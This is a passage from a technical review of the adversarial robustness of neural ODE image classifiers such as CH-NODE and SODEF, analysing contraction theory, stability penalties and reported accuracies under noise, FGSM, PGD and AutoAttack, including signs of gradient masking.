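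In addition, the theorem applies to continuous time, but the MNIST networks used Euler steps of h = 0.1. In line with Haber and Ruthotto's stability condition, Euler's method shrinks disturbances under dz/dt = -λz only if h is below 2/λ, so with h = 0.1 they grow for any λ above 20.

Strong damping can push the network past this limit. Suppose K is the identity matrix, γ is 25 and the state lies where tanh has a slope of 1. Gaps then decay at a rate of about 25 in continuous time, but each Euler step multiplies them by about 1.5. Smaller weights avoid the problem. If K is half the identity, the theorem requires a γ of only about 12.5, and the fastest decay rate falls to about 3. Zakwan and colleagues leave discretisations that preserve contraction to future work.

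The third limit is that the bound doesn't cover the convolutional layer before the ODE or the final layer after it, and either can undo the contraction. If the ODE halves every distance, it also halves the gaps between classes, and doubling the final layer's weights restores the original sensitivity.

In *Approximation properties of neural ODEs*, De Marinis, Murari and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for a simpler neural ODE. They show that a network whose ODE has limited sensitivity can still approximate any continuous function, however steep, if the layers around the ODE are unrestricted. It loses this ability only when the weights of those layers are also limited, as they are in designs that certify every step from pixels to scores.

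### The MNIST experiment

Zakwan and colleagues compared CH-NODE with a residual network and an H-DNN, each with 4, 8 or 12 layers between a convolutional input layer and the output layer. They trained all of them on clean MNIST digits, then corrupted the test images in two ways. Gaussian noise, with a variance of 0.05 or 0.2, adds an independent random number to each pixel. Salt-and-pepper noise turns 5% or 20% of the pixels black or white. They averaged each result on noisy images over ten corrupted copies of the test set.

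| Layers | Network | Clean | Gaussian, 0.05 | Gaussian, 0.2 | Salt-and-pepper, 5% | Salt-and-pepper, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ResNet | 97.01% | 63.00% | 52.56% | 59.8% | 42.02% |
| 4 | H-DNN | 94.60% | 31.12% | 26.65% | 30.52% | 23.83% |
| 4 | CH-NODE | 92.38% | 81.30% | 77.69% | 79.86% | 63.84% |
| 8 | ResNet | 97.28% | 32.99% | 30.56% | 30.27% | 28.11% |
| 8 | H-DNN | 95.17% | 60.8% | 49.88% | 61.15% | 45.62% |
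| 8 | CH-NODE | 89.01% | 86.33% | 81.85% | 84.22% | 72.18% |
| 12 | ResNet | 96.86% | 39.13% | 34.04% | 41.04% | 29.80% |
| 12 | H-DNN | 95.23% | 26.79% | 23.53% | 27.48% | 22.75% |
| 12 | CH-NODE | 89.76% | 85.68% | 80.97% | 84.88% | 72.82% |

CH-NODE was the most accurate network under every kind of noise and the least accurate on clean images. At 12 layers, the stronger Gaussian noise lowered CH-NODE's accuracy by about 9 points and the residual network's by about 63, but CH-NODE was 7 points less accurate on clean images. It misclassified one clean MNIST digit in ten, which is poor given that the neural ODE of Chen and colleagues misclassified about one in 240.

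Under the stronger Gaussian noise, the H-DNN's accuracy was erratic, at 27% with 4 layers, 50% with 8 and 24% with 12. Accuracy under noise may vary a lot from one trained network to the next, and averaging over noisy test sets doesn't remove that variation. CH-NODE's lead is more convincing because it appears at all three depths.

For the paper's one worst-case measurement, Zakwan and colleagues trained an ordinary neural ODE and a CH-NODE to separate six points in a plane, three from each class. They measured how far all the points could move, in any direction, before a misclassification became possible. This radius was 0.21 for the ordinary network and 0.7 for the CH-NODE. The result supports the idea behind the design, but the test used only two dimensions, while an MNIST image has 784 pixels.

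### Why noise is a weak substitute for an attack

To see how much the number of pixels matters, suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 784 pixel values by the same weight a and adds the results to get a score w·x. The Euclidean norm ‖w‖ of the weights is then a√784 = 28a.

An attacker who adds ε to every pixel shifts the score by 784aε, or 28ε‖w‖. Independent noise with standard deviation s pushes some pixels up and others down, so most of the changes cancel and the shift in the score has a standard deviation of only s‖w‖.

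The stronger Gaussian noise in the experiment has a standard deviation of √0.2, about 0.45. It typically shifts this score as much as an attack with ε = 0.45/28, or about 0.016. An attack with ε = 0.1 shifts the score by 2.8‖w‖, which is more than six standard deviations of the noise's effect on the score. A network could therefore classify almost every noisy image correctly and still fail under a far smaller deliberate change.

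Equal weights give the largest possible difference. If the score depended on a single pixel, the factor of 28 would fall to 1. Real networks are also not linear, so this calculation can't convert CH-NODE's 80.97% under noise into a robust accuracy, which only an attack or a proof could provide.

### A later test with attacks

No one seems to have published a test of CH-NODE under attack. The closest is a test of a related design by the same researchers. In *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025) replaced the Hamiltonian equation with dz/dt = σ(Wz + b), where W is a convolution. The dynamics contract if each diagonal entry of W is negative enough to outweigh the other entries in its row and column. For a 3 × 3 filter that maps a channel to itself, the diagonal entry is the filter's centre weight. During training, they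 penalised filters that violated this condition, which encourages contraction but doesn't guarantee it.

They trained ten copies of each network on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The table shows the average accuracy under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and under two white-box attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.03.

| Dataset | Neural ODE | Clean | Noise | FGSM | PGD |
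|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 98% | 65% | 42% | 36% |
| MNIST | with penalty | 98% | 94% | 68% | 66% |
| FashionMNIST | ordinary | 88% | 75% | 13% | 11% |
| FashionMNIST | with penalty | 88% | 85% | 28% | 26% |

The penalty improved accuracy under both attacks without lowering clean accuracy. On FashionMNIST, however, the penalised network lost only 3 points of accuracy under the noise but 62 under PGD, although the noise was typically larger at each pixel. On MNIST, the accuracy of the ten ordinary networks under this noise had a standard deviation of 23 points, which confirms that accuracy under noise can depend heavily on the training run.

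Zakwan and colleagues checked for obfuscated gradients by computing adversarial examples on ordinary neural ODEs of the same architecture and trying them on the penalised ones. With MNIST changes of up to 0.03, accuracy was 89.3% under this transferred PGD attack and 64.9% under direct PGD. The direct, white-box attack was stronger, as expected when gradients are not obfuscated, and PGD was at least as strong as FGSM at every size they tried. These are good signs, though an attack with a margin loss or a black-box search such as SPSA would have been a harder test. The limit of 0.03 is also small for MNIST, where researchers often allow 0.3.

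It is less clear that contraction caused the improvement. The integration time was only 0.1. Under the paper's definition of contraction, the chosen rate of 2 means that distances shrink by 18% in that time, but the matrix condition behind the penalty guarantees only about 10%. Raising the rate in the penalty from 0.1 to 15 did not significantly change accuracy on clean, noisy or FGSM-attacked images. The penalty may help partly by changing the filters in some other way.

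### The logarithmic norm

Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues (2024), in *Contractivity of neural ODEs*, measure how fast trajectories can separate and then change the weights to slow them down. Their network solves

dz/dt = σ(Az + b)

where the slope of σ always lies between a positive number m and 1. In the experiments, m is 0.1. The Jacobian is DA, where D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes at the current state.

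The logarithmic norm of a matrix B, written μ(B), is the largest eigenvalue of (B + Bᵀ)/2, which Tsukamoto and colleagues also use in their contraction test. It is the fastest rate at which the length of a vector v can grow under dv/dt = Bv. The eigenvalues of B itself don't give this rate. For example, the matrix with rows (-1, 4) and (0, -1) has only the eigenvalue -1, but its logarithmic norm is 1, so some vectors grow before they decay. Guglielmi and colleagues warn that negative eigenvalues of DA would not guarantee stability, which was the gap in SONet's proof.

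They define δ as the largest value of μ(DA) for any permitted D. The distance between two trajectories can then grow at a rate of at most δ, which gives

distance at time T ≤ exp(δT) × distance at time 0.

With T = 1, the flow, which maps z(0) to z(T), has a Lipschitz constant of at most exp(δ). The flow contracts if δ is negative. If δ is positive but small, the flow may amplify a disturbance, but only moderately.

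Finding δ is an optimisation problem. In general, each slope in the worst-case D is either m or 1. With 64 entries, there are 2⁶⁴ combinations, too many to try, so the researchers follow the gradient of the eigenvalue with respect to the slopes.

The method in the 2024 paper recalculates the worst case after every training step and, when necessary, subtracts a multiple of the identity matrix from A until the flow no longer expands. On MNIST, FGSM perturbations of up to 0.06 reduced an ordinary neural ODE's accuracy to 34.30%, while the stabilised one kept 57.69%. Stabilisation lowered clean accuracy only from 97.07% to 96.84%.

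When Guglielmi and colleagues increased the Euler step from 0.05 to 0.33, the stabilised network's clean accuracy fell to 94.72%, but its FGSM accuracy rose to 63.54%. They thought contraction was starting to weaken at the larger step, so FGSM accuracy evidently doesn't track contraction closely.

### The smallest change to the weights

Image classifiers are not stable by default. De Marinis, Murari and colleagues give δ ≈ 4.65 for an ordinary MNIST network, which allows the flow to amplify a disturbance by a factor of up to about 105. Forcing δ to zero can reduce accuracy, so De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) aim for a moderate positive value in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*.

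The algorithm looks for the smallest matrix Δ for which A + Δ reaches the target δ, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Its inner loop fixes the size of Δ and searches for the pattern of changes that best lowers the growth rates above the target. Its outer loop adjusts the size until the change is just large enough. In a second version, Δ may change only the diagonal of A.

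The researchers first train an ordinary network, then replace A with A + Δ and retrain the other weights while fixing the norms of the layers before and after the ODE. The product of these norms and exp(δ) bounds the sensitivity of the whole classifier, whereas CH-NODE's bound doesn't cover the whole classifier. They use the bound to guide training and don't report certified accuracy. The method roughly doubles the training time, and the search for Δ takes only a few seconds for a 64 × 64 matrix.

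The table gives accuracy under FGSM. The fourth network uses the 2024 method of shifting A by a multiple of the identity. The last network solves dz/dt = -Aᵀσ(Az + b), which never increases the distance between two solutions. This is also the CH-NODE equation with γ = 1 and without J, L and κ.

| Network | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 0.04 | MNIST, 0.12 | FashionMNIST, clean | FashionMNIST, 0.03 | FashionMNIST, 0.06 |
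|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.67% | 74.70% | 6.20% | 88.24% | 41.97% | 10.94% |
| Smallest change | 97.72% | 90.33% | 46.89% | 88.44% | 65.11% | 43.96% |
| Smallest diagonal change | 97.79% | 88.13% | 46.71% | 88.35% | 68.32% | 53.01% |
| Identity shift | 91.01% | 82.07% | 44.03% | 84.04% | 66.19% | 45.97% |
| Non-expansive | 90.20% | 81.08% | 43.72% | 83.32% | 62.86% | 41.43% |

Under the largest MNIST attack, the two minimal changes were only about 3 points better than the simpler stable designs. Their advantage was clearer on clean images, where they kept the accuracy that those designs lost.

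The table makes the method look better than it would in practice, because De Marinis and colleagues chose the target δ separately for each attack size, using images held back from the training set. The 97.72% on clean MNIST digits and the 46.89% under the largest attack may therefore come from different networks. A defender has to deploy one network without knowing how large the attack will be.

The only other attack was the fast gradient method (FGM), which also takes a single gradient step but limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. On FashionMNIST, FGM perturbations of length 1.2 reduced accuracy to 13.58% for the ordinary network and 51.54% for the one with the diagonal change. On CIFAR-10, FGSM perturbations of up to 0.006, about a fifth of the usual 8/255, reduced accuracy to 32.11% and 47.87%, respectively.

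No later paper seems to have tested these networks with PGD, CW or AutoAttack. In the 2025 tests by Zakwan and colleagues, PGD lowered the penalised networks' accuracy by only about 2 points more than FGSM, so one-step results on small networks need not be badly wrong. But those attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.03. At 0.12, the gradient at the original image is a much less reliable guide, and an attack that recomputes it at every step could lower accuracy considerably more.

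The constant δ also covers every combination of slopes, including some that real images may never produce. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) instead measures how much the flow stretches the neighbourhood of each input by time T. Training then suppresses the stretching where it is large. This measure is less pessimistic than exp(δ), but it describes only very small disturbances and doesn't give a bound for an attack of a fixed size.

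## SODEF: training features to sit near stable equilibria

Dynamics that contract everywhere draw images of every class towards the same equilibrium. Kang and colleagues instead designed SODEF, presented at NeurIPS in 2021, to have several stable equilibria. They add penalties to the training loss that push each image's starting state z(0) towards an equilibrium and push that equilibrium towards stability, without choosing the locations of the equilibria in advance.

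SODEF has the usual structure of a feature extractor, an ODE and a final layer, and the ODE's function f does not depend on time. In the CIFAR-10 version that Croce and colleagues later retested, the integration time T was 5. SODEF's new elements are the design of its final layer and its loss.

### Spreading the class vectors apart

The final layer holds one vector per class, and a class's score is the dot product of its vector with z(T). Most classifiers learn these vectors. Kang and colleagues worried that the equilibria of different classes might end up close together, leaving each with only a small stable neighbourhood. They therefore chose the vectors before training and kept them fixed, giving each a length of 1 and making the angles between them as wide as possible.

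For unit vectors, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. Let a be the largest cosine between any two of the k class vectors. The squared length of the sum of all the vectors is k plus the dot products of the k(k - 1) ordered pairs. A squared length can't be negative, so

0 ≤ k + k(k - 1)a, which gives a ≥ 1/(1 - k).

For two vectors, this limit is -1, reached when they point in opposite directions. For three, it is -1/2, reached when they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. For ten classes, it is -1/9, which corresponds to an angle of about 96° between any two vectors.

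To construct the vectors, Kang and colleagues put the required dot products in a k × k matrix B, with 1 on the diagonal and 1/(1 - k) everywhere else. They decompose it as B = UΣUᵀ, where the columns of U are the eigenvectors of B and Σ is a diagonal matrix of its eigenvalues. The columns of Σ^(1/2)Uᵀ then have the required dot products. If the state has more than k entries, multiplying the vectors by a matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1 maps them into the larger space without changing their angles.

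If z(T) lands exactly on the vector of the right class, then with ten classes that class scores 1 and each of the others scores -1/9. No shift of z(T) shorter than half the distance between two class vectors, about 0.745, can then change the prediction. With ten perpendicular vectors this limit would be 0.707, so the optimal arrangement raises it by only about 5%.

An experiment in the supplement to Kang, Song and colleagues' paper also suggests that keeping the layer fixed matters more than the exact angles. Under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, a simplified SODEF scored 29.2% with the optimal vectors, 24.7% with random perpendicular ones and 5.6% with a trainable layer.

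The simplified network used the linear equation dz/dt = -CCᵀz, where C is a learned square matrix. If C is invertible, every state flows to the origin, which is the only equilibrium. The experiment therefore tested the final layer with stable dynamics, but not with a separate equilibrium for each class.

### The three penalties

In the full design, f is nonlinear and can have many equilibria. Let J be the Jacobian of f at z(0), so that Jᵢⱼ measures how the speed of coordinate i responds to coordinate j. (J no longer means the antisymmetric matrix of the Hamiltonian designs.) Kang and colleagues impose three constraints, each on an average over the distribution of features:

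- The length of f(z(0)) is below a small number ε, so the state hardly moves at first.
- Every diagonal entry Jᵢᵢ is negative, so each coordinate counteracts its own disturbances.
- In every row, |Jᵢᵢ| exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. A matrix with this property is strictly diagonally dominant.

Training can't easily enforce constraints like these exactly, so the loss replaces them with penalties:

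cross-entropy + α₁‖f(z(0))‖ + α₂ exp(Σᵢ Jᵢᵢ) + α₃ exp(Σᵢ(-|Jᵢᵢ| + Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Jᵢⱼ|))

The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ set the strength of each penalty. Without the exponentials, the network could lower its loss indefinitely by making the Jacobian's diagonal more negative, and the penalties would outweigh the classification task. An exponential can't fall below zero, so making the diagonal more negative lowers the loss by less and less.

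The first penalty resembles one in TisODE, an earlier design in which Yan and colleagues trained a neural ODE so that its state would change as little as possible between times T and 2T. Kang and colleagues object that f = 0 satisfies this requirement perfectly but gives no protection.

### Why diagonal dominance makes an equilibrium stable

The second and third constraints together force every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, by a result known as the Levy–Desplanques theorem. The proof is short. Take an eigenvalue λ with eigenvector v, and let vᵢ be the entry of v with the largest absolute value. Row i of the equation Jv = λv gives

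(λ - Jᵢᵢ)vᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ Jᵢⱼvⱼ.

No vⱼ on the right is larger in absolute value than vᵢ, so the distance between λ and Jᵢᵢ is at most the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in row i. If Jᵢᵢ is negative and its absolute value is larger than that sum, λ has a negative real part.

For example, the matrix with rows (-3, 1) and (1, -2) has a negative diagonal and is diagonally dominant, since 3 > 1 and 2 > 1. By the theorem, each eigenvalue lies within 1 of -3 or -2, so both are at most -1. Solving λ² + 5λ + 5 = 0 gives their actual values, about -1.38 and -3.62.

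Diagonal dominance helps SODEF because it is a stronger condition than negative eigenvalues. Suppose a small gap between two trajectories has entries p and q and changes according to this matrix. If p is larger in absolute value, it shrinks at a rate of at least 3 - 1 = 2. If q is larger, it shrinks at a rate of at least 2 - 1 = 1. The larger entry still shrinks when the Jacobian changes along the way, provided the Jacobian remains diagonally dominant with a negative diagonal. Negative eigenvalues alone don't guarantee this, which is why the proof for SONet failed.

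However, these conditions can't hold everywhere in a network with several equilibria, because the dynamics would then contract everywhere and could have at most one equilibrium. At least one condition must fail somewhere between the equilibria, and a class boundary may well run through that region. SODEF's penalties apply only at the features of training images.

Kang and colleagues chose these conditions because calculating the eigenvalues of a large Jacobian takes a lot of computation. *Eigen-informed NeuralODEs* (2023) puts the eigenvalues directly into the training loss. It notes that computing the Jacobian isn't trivial either, though some solvers already do so. SODEF needs the full Jacobian for its third penalty anyway, so its conditions avoid only the eigenvalue calculation.

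### A loss that can prefer an unstable Jacobian

The constraints apply to each coordinate separately, but the penalties sum over all the coordinates before taking the exponential, so a very negative entry can offset a positive one. The following comparison, which is not from the SODEF paper, is between the stable matrix above and the diagonal matrix diag(-10, 1).

| Jacobian | Eigenvalues | Diagonal penalty | Dominance penalty |
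|---|---|---|---|
| rows (-3, 1) and (1, -2) | -1.38 and -3.62 | exp(-5) ≈ 0.0067 | exp(-3) ≈ 0.050 |
| diag(-10, 1) | -10 and 1 | exp(-9) ≈ 0.00012 | exp(-11) ≈ 0.000017 |

The second matrix does better on both penalties, although it is unstable. If it governed the motion until T = 5, a disturbance of 0.1 in the second coordinate would grow to about 15. The harmful entry, 1, lowers the dominance penalty as much as -1 would, because the penalty uses the absolute value of Jᵢᵢ.

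Taking the exponential of each diagonal entry before adding would rank these two matrices correctly. The diagonal penalty would then be about 0.19 for the stable matrix and 2.7 for the unstable one.

Very weak attraction can also nearly satisfy the penalties. Suppose the state has 64 coordinates, every diagonal entry is -0.1 and all other entries are zero. Both sums are then -6.4 and both penalties are about 0.0017, so stronger attraction would barely reduce the training loss. Yet 61% of a disturbance would remain at T = 5.

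Trained SODEF networks may still be stable. Kang and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues at z(0) and found that their real parts were all negative for SODEF, whereas many were positive for an ordinary neural ODE. But they observed this in one trained network, and the loss doesn't guarantee it. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) therefore overstates the result by describing SODEF as having "forced" the eigenvalues to have negative real parts.

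The classification loss may do some of the stabilising itself. Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODEs for classification purposes*, built a neural ODE with one equilibrium per class at a position chosen beforehand. Their equation is

dz/dt = -z + A₁σ(A₂z + b₂) + b₁.

Once A₂, b₁ and b₂ are known, requiring dz/dt = 0 at the chosen points gives a set of linear equations for A₁. The method solves these equations exactly and lets training adjust only the part of A₁ that can change without violating them. The chosen points therefore remain equilibria throughout training, but they may not be stable. Pacifico and colleagues started some networks with equilibria that were unstable in every direction, and training on the classification loss alone made those equilibria stable.

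That loss directly trained trajectories to reach the right equilibrium. SODEF's final layer can classify an input correctly as long as z(T) points in roughly the right direction, so its classification loss does less to make the equilibria stable.

### Conditions at the starting state only

Even the exact constraints allow exceptions, because they apply to averages over images. If a diagonal entry is -10 for half of all images and 1 for the other half, its average is -4.5, so the constraint holds even though half of the images violate it. The loss is stricter here because it takes the exponential for each image before averaging, so an image whose diagonal entries have a positive sum receives a large penalty.

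The constraints also don't guarantee a nearby equilibrium, because they apply at z(0), which is usually not an equilibrium itself. For example, if dz/dt = exp(-z) and z(0) = 5, the initial speed is about 0.0067 and the Jacobian is about -0.0067, so all three constraints hold for ε = 0.01. But exp(-z) is never zero, so there is no equilibrium and the state drifts upwards forever.

A steeper slope would rule this out if it persisted. In one dimension, if the speed at z(0) is 0.01 and the slope of f stays at or below -1 nearby, f must reach zero within a distance of 0.01. SODEF's penalties encourage a steep slope at z(0), but they don't control how far it extends or measure the Jacobian later on the trajectory.

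### Why every feature can't be an equilibrium

Ideally, every image's features would sit exactly on a stable equilibrium. Kang and colleagues show that this is possible for any finite set of distinct features, because there is a smooth f that is zero at all of those points and has any chosen Jacobian at each. Each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 could have its own stable equilibrium.

New images would generally fall between those points. Kang and colleagues therefore treat features as draws from a probability distribution, and prove that the ideal is impossible if the distribution is continuous on some open region. Suppose almost every feature in the region were an equilibrium. If f were nonzero at any point there, continuity would make it nonzero in a small ball around that point, and some features would fall inside the ball. So f would have to be zero throughout the region. Its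 Jacobian would then also be zero, so its eigenvalues would be zero instead of negative.

A stable equilibrium attracts nearby points, so those points move and can't be equilibria themselves. The penalties on f and on its Jacobian therefore conflict unless each class's features lie close together.

### The weaker theorem

Kang and colleagues replace the impossible ideal with a theorem that allows slow movement. For any ε > 0, there is an f with finitely many stable equilibria for which all three constraints hold. The proof picks a point c inside the region that a class's features occupy, and throughout that region sets

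f(z) = -β(z - c), with β > 0.

The Jacobian is then -β times the identity matrix, so it is diagonally dominant with a negative diagonal. The proof repeats this for every class and extends f smoothly to the space between the regions. Since the regions are bounded, a small enough β keeps the speed below ε everywhere in them.

A small β also makes the attraction weak. If a class's features lie up to 1 away from c and ε is 0.01, then β has to be about 0.01, and a disturbance would shrink by only 5% by T = 5. The network can avoid this trade-off if the feature extractor gathers each class tightly around one point, because β can then be large while f stays small. Much of the defence would then depend on the feature extractor.

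The theorem also doesn't guarantee that every feature reaches its class's equilibrium. Under the equation above, a state moves straight toward c. If the class's region is shaped like a horseshoe, that path may leave the region and pass through space where the proof doesn't determine the direction of f.

The theorem also assumes that the regions of different classes don't overlap, since otherwise f would need two different values at the same point. This is plausible if the distribution includes only clean images, but then the constraints don't cover attacked images whose features fall outside the regions. If the distribution also includes attacked images, the theorem assumes that an attacker can't give a picture of a cat the same features as a picture of a dog, even though a defence is supposed to establish this.

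### How large are the basins?

If every eigenvalue of the Jacobian at an equilibrium has a negative real part, the equilibrium attracts all states within some distance, but the eigenvalues don't determine that distance. For example, dz/dt = z - z³ has stable equilibria at -1 and 1, dz/dt = z - 100z³ has them at -0.1 and 0.1, and the slope of f is -2 at all four. SODEF's penalties are therefore the same at each of them. But a disturbance of 0.2 towards zero leaves a state at 1 in the same basin, while it moves a state at 0.1 to -0.1, the equilibrium for the wrong class.

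The fixed final layer rewards the network for giving the classes different values of z(T), which requires different trajectories, but it doesn't control how close a clean image's z(0) lies to a basin boundary. Designs such as Zubov-Net, introduced by Luo, Zou and Huang (2025) in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, shape the basins directly. Luo et al. criticise SODEF for treating each clean image as its own equilibrium and overlooking the basin of the class as a whole. This criticism fits SODEF's loss well, since the first penalty pushes the velocity at every z(0) towards zero, though the existence theorem uses one equilibrium per class.

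Basin size can be guaranteed in simpler settings. *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (2026) learns the equation together with a Lyapunov function so that the basin is exactly the set of states where the function is below 1. Evaluating the function therefore shows whether a state is in the basin. The method handles a single equilibrium at the origin and leaves multiple equilibria to future work. The researchers tested it on three two-dimensional systems, which have far fewer dimensions than the feature space of an image classifier.

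### How far can an attacker move z(0)?

Even a known basin size would not be enough to guarantee robustness without a limit on how much the feature extractor stretches distances. If it can stretch them by a factor of up to 10, a change of length 0.5 in the image could move z(0) by as much as 5, and the basin would have to extend at least that far in the attacker's direction. SODEF's loss has no term that limits this factor. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that an exact bound on the perturbations SODEF withstands is hard to derive because it depends on the dataset and the trained weights.

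One SODEF experiment bypassed the feature extractor and applied FGSM directly to z(0). SODEF kept 59.9% accuracy at ε = 0.5, compared with 18.5% for an ordinary neural ODE. This suggests that the ODE and the final layer absorb some disturbances of the features, at least those that a one-step attack finds. The experiment didn't measure how large a disturbance of z(0) an attacker can cause by changing pixels.

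For some of the CIFAR-10 tests, Kang and colleagues attached SODEF to a network pretrained with TRADES and froze that network's weights. The feature extractor therefore responds to a changed pixel exactly as it did before. Adversarial training had already made it fairly robust, so SODEF's contribution is whatever accuracy it adds over the TRADES network alone.

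## SODEF retested with transfer attacks

Kang and colleagues reported two main results under AutoAttack. SODEF raised accuracy by 4 to 8 points when attached to a CIFAR-10 network that TRADES had already made robust. It reached about 80% accuracy when attached to a normally trained network and run for long enough. Croce and colleagues retested the first result with adversarial images made by attacking the static model, and SODEF's advantage disappeared. No one seems to have retested the result for the normally trained network.

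### Results with normally trained extractors

Kang and colleagues first tested SODEF with FGSM and PGD-20. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 68.05% under FGSM and 55.59% under PGD. The corresponding figures were 63.36% and 45.25% on MNIST, and 37.67% and 22.35% on CIFAR-100. Under PGD on CIFAR-100, TisODE, an earlier design, scored 6.82%, and the pretrained network without an ODE scored 2.39%.

The PGD attack was crude because its step size was as large as its whole perturbation limit. The supplement by Kang and colleagues gives both the l-infinity limit and the step size on CIFAR-10 as 0.1. The pixel values had been divided by their standard deviation, so this limit is about 0.02, or 5/255, on the usual 0-to-1 scale. A step this large tends to move pixel values from one end of the permitted range to the other, and the attack can't settle on values in between.

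Kang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack with an l2 limit of 0.5 at several integration times. Clean accuracy stayed near 88% on CIFAR-100 and 95% on CIFAR-10 throughout. The last four columns of the table give accuracy under each of AutoAttack's four attacks.

| T | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, margin | FAB | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.87% | 3.34% | 8.59% | 9.49% | 95.05% | 80.30% |
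| 7 | 30.66% | 24.22% | 73.05% | 71.06% | 94.92% | 81.30% |
| 8 | 78.80% | 80.16% | 92.41% | 92.19% | 95.10% | 80.86% |
| 10 | 79.10% | 82.81% | 92.67% | 91.80% | 95.02% | 85.55% |

(The four separate attacks are on CIFAR-10.)

At T = 5, SODEF had almost no robustness to AutoAttack, yet its accuracy under PGD was 55.59%. The two attacks had different limits, but PGD could make changes with a Euclidean length of up to about 1.1, more than twice AutoAttack's 0.5, so it had probably missed most of the adversarial examples.

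Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 74 points between T = 5 and T = 8. If the figure for T = 10 were right, a normally trained network with SODEF would lose only 9 points to the attack. That network would also be more robust on a hundred classes than the TRADES version of SODEF was on ten, which scored 67.75% under the same limit.

### Signs that the attacks failed

FAB, which relies on gradients, gives the clearest evidence. At T = 5, SODEF's CIFAR-10 accuracy under FAB was 95.05%, the same as its clean accuracy. Yet the two APGD attacks fooled the same network on most images, so FAB failed to find adversarial examples that were plentiful. At T = 1, FAB had still partly worked, reducing accuracy to 26.95%.

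The APGD attacks failed in much the same way, but at a longer integration time. Accuracy under the cross-entropy version rose from 8.59% at T = 5 to 92.41% at T = 8. Over the same range, accuracy under Square, which doesn't use gradients, barely changed. Square was the strongest of the four attacks at T = 8 and T = 10, which is a standard sign of obfuscated gradients.

The 85.55% accuracy under Square alone is weak evidence of true robustness at T = 10. At T = 5, Square left accuracy at 80.30%, although other attacks showed that nearly every image had an adversarial example within the limit. Square is a weak attack on this network at this limit, so AutoAttack finds few adversarial examples once its gradient-based attacks stop working.

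This may be enough to explain the CIFAR-100 result. Without any ODE, the CIFAR-100 network kept 79.30% accuracy under FAB alone and 84.52% under Square alone. A layer that only disabled the two APGD attacks could therefore raise accuracy under AutoAttack to nearly 79%. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a different kind of network whose masked gradients also defeated AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, including FAB.

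The figures for AutoAttack's four separate attacks are also inconsistent with its overall result. AutoAttack should break an image only if at least one of the four does, so it can't lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate reductions. On CIFAR-10 at T = 7, the four separate runs lowered accuracy by 59 points in total, while AutoAttack lowered it by 71. On CIFAR-100 at T = 10, the totals were 6.3 and 9.0 points. The attacks must have missed images in one run that they broke in another, and with this much variation, a single run is a poor guide to how many images are safe.

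### Results with a TRADES extractor

Because the TRADES extractor was frozen, any gain must come from the ODE and the new final layer. The table, from Kang and colleagues' code repository, gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at the usual perturbation limits.

| Attack | TRADES, l-infinity | With SODEF, l-infinity | Change in points | TRADES, l2 | With SODEF, l2 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
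| None | 85.48% | 85.18% | -0.30 | 85.48% | 85.18% | -0.30 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 56.08% | 70.90% | +14.82 | 61.74% | 74.35% | +12.61 |
| APGD, margin | 53.70% | 64.15% | +10.45 | 59.22% | 68.55% | +9.33 |
| FAB | 54.18% | 82.92% | +28.74 | 60.31% | 83.15% | +22.84 |
| Square | 59.12% | 62.21% | +3.09 | 72.65% | 76.02% | +3.37 |
| AutoAttack | 53.69% | 57.76% | +4.07 | 59.42% | 67.75% | +8.33 |

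Under AutoAttack, SODEF appears to add 4.07 points for l-infinity and 8.33 for l2, but the gain depends heavily on the attack. For l-infinity, it is 3 points under the black-box Square attack, 10 and 15 under the two APGD attacks, and 29 under FAB. If SODEF had made adversarial examples rarer, we would expect Square's success rate to fall about as much as the others'.

On TRADES alone, Square was the weakest of the four attacks, as it usually is on adversarially trained networks. With SODEF attached, it became the strongest for l-infinity, reducing accuracy to 62.21%, compared with 64.15% for the better APGD attack. For l2, the margin version of APGD remained much stronger than Square, which made the larger l2 gain look more trustworthy than it turned out to be.

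### Two transfer tests that disagree

Kang and colleagues did check for obfuscated gradients. In the main paper, they attacked the CIFAR-10 network with PGD images computed on a substitute network, and its accuracy was 34%, compared with 55.59% under direct PGD. The substitute attack was much stronger than the white-box one, which is another symptom of gradient masking.

They attributed the drop to the numerical solver, citing Huang and colleagues' finding that adaptive step sizes can mask gradients. They replied that SODEF still outperforms the other ODE models. That may well be true, but it doesn't support the 55.59% figure. The 34% is only an upper bound, because it comes from one transferred attack.

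The solver alone is also unlikely to explain why APGD works well at T = 5 but hardly at all at T = 8. Strong attraction over a long integration time can shrink the attacker's gradient with any solver.

Kang and colleagues compared five solvers, three of them with fixed steps of 0.05, and found that accuracy under FGSM stayed between 68% and 71%. But FGSM computes only one gradient, so this comparison can't show whether variable step sizes hinder an attack that computes many gradients.

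The supplement reports a second transfer test with the opposite result. This test used the simplified linear ODE, dz/dt = -CCᵀz, and attack images made on two substitute networks without an ODE, one with a trainable final layer and one with SODEF's fixed class vectors. SODEF's accuracy was 29.2% under direct PGD, compared with 43.9% and 51.3% on the transferred images. Kang and colleagues concluded that the ODE does not mask gradients under PGD.

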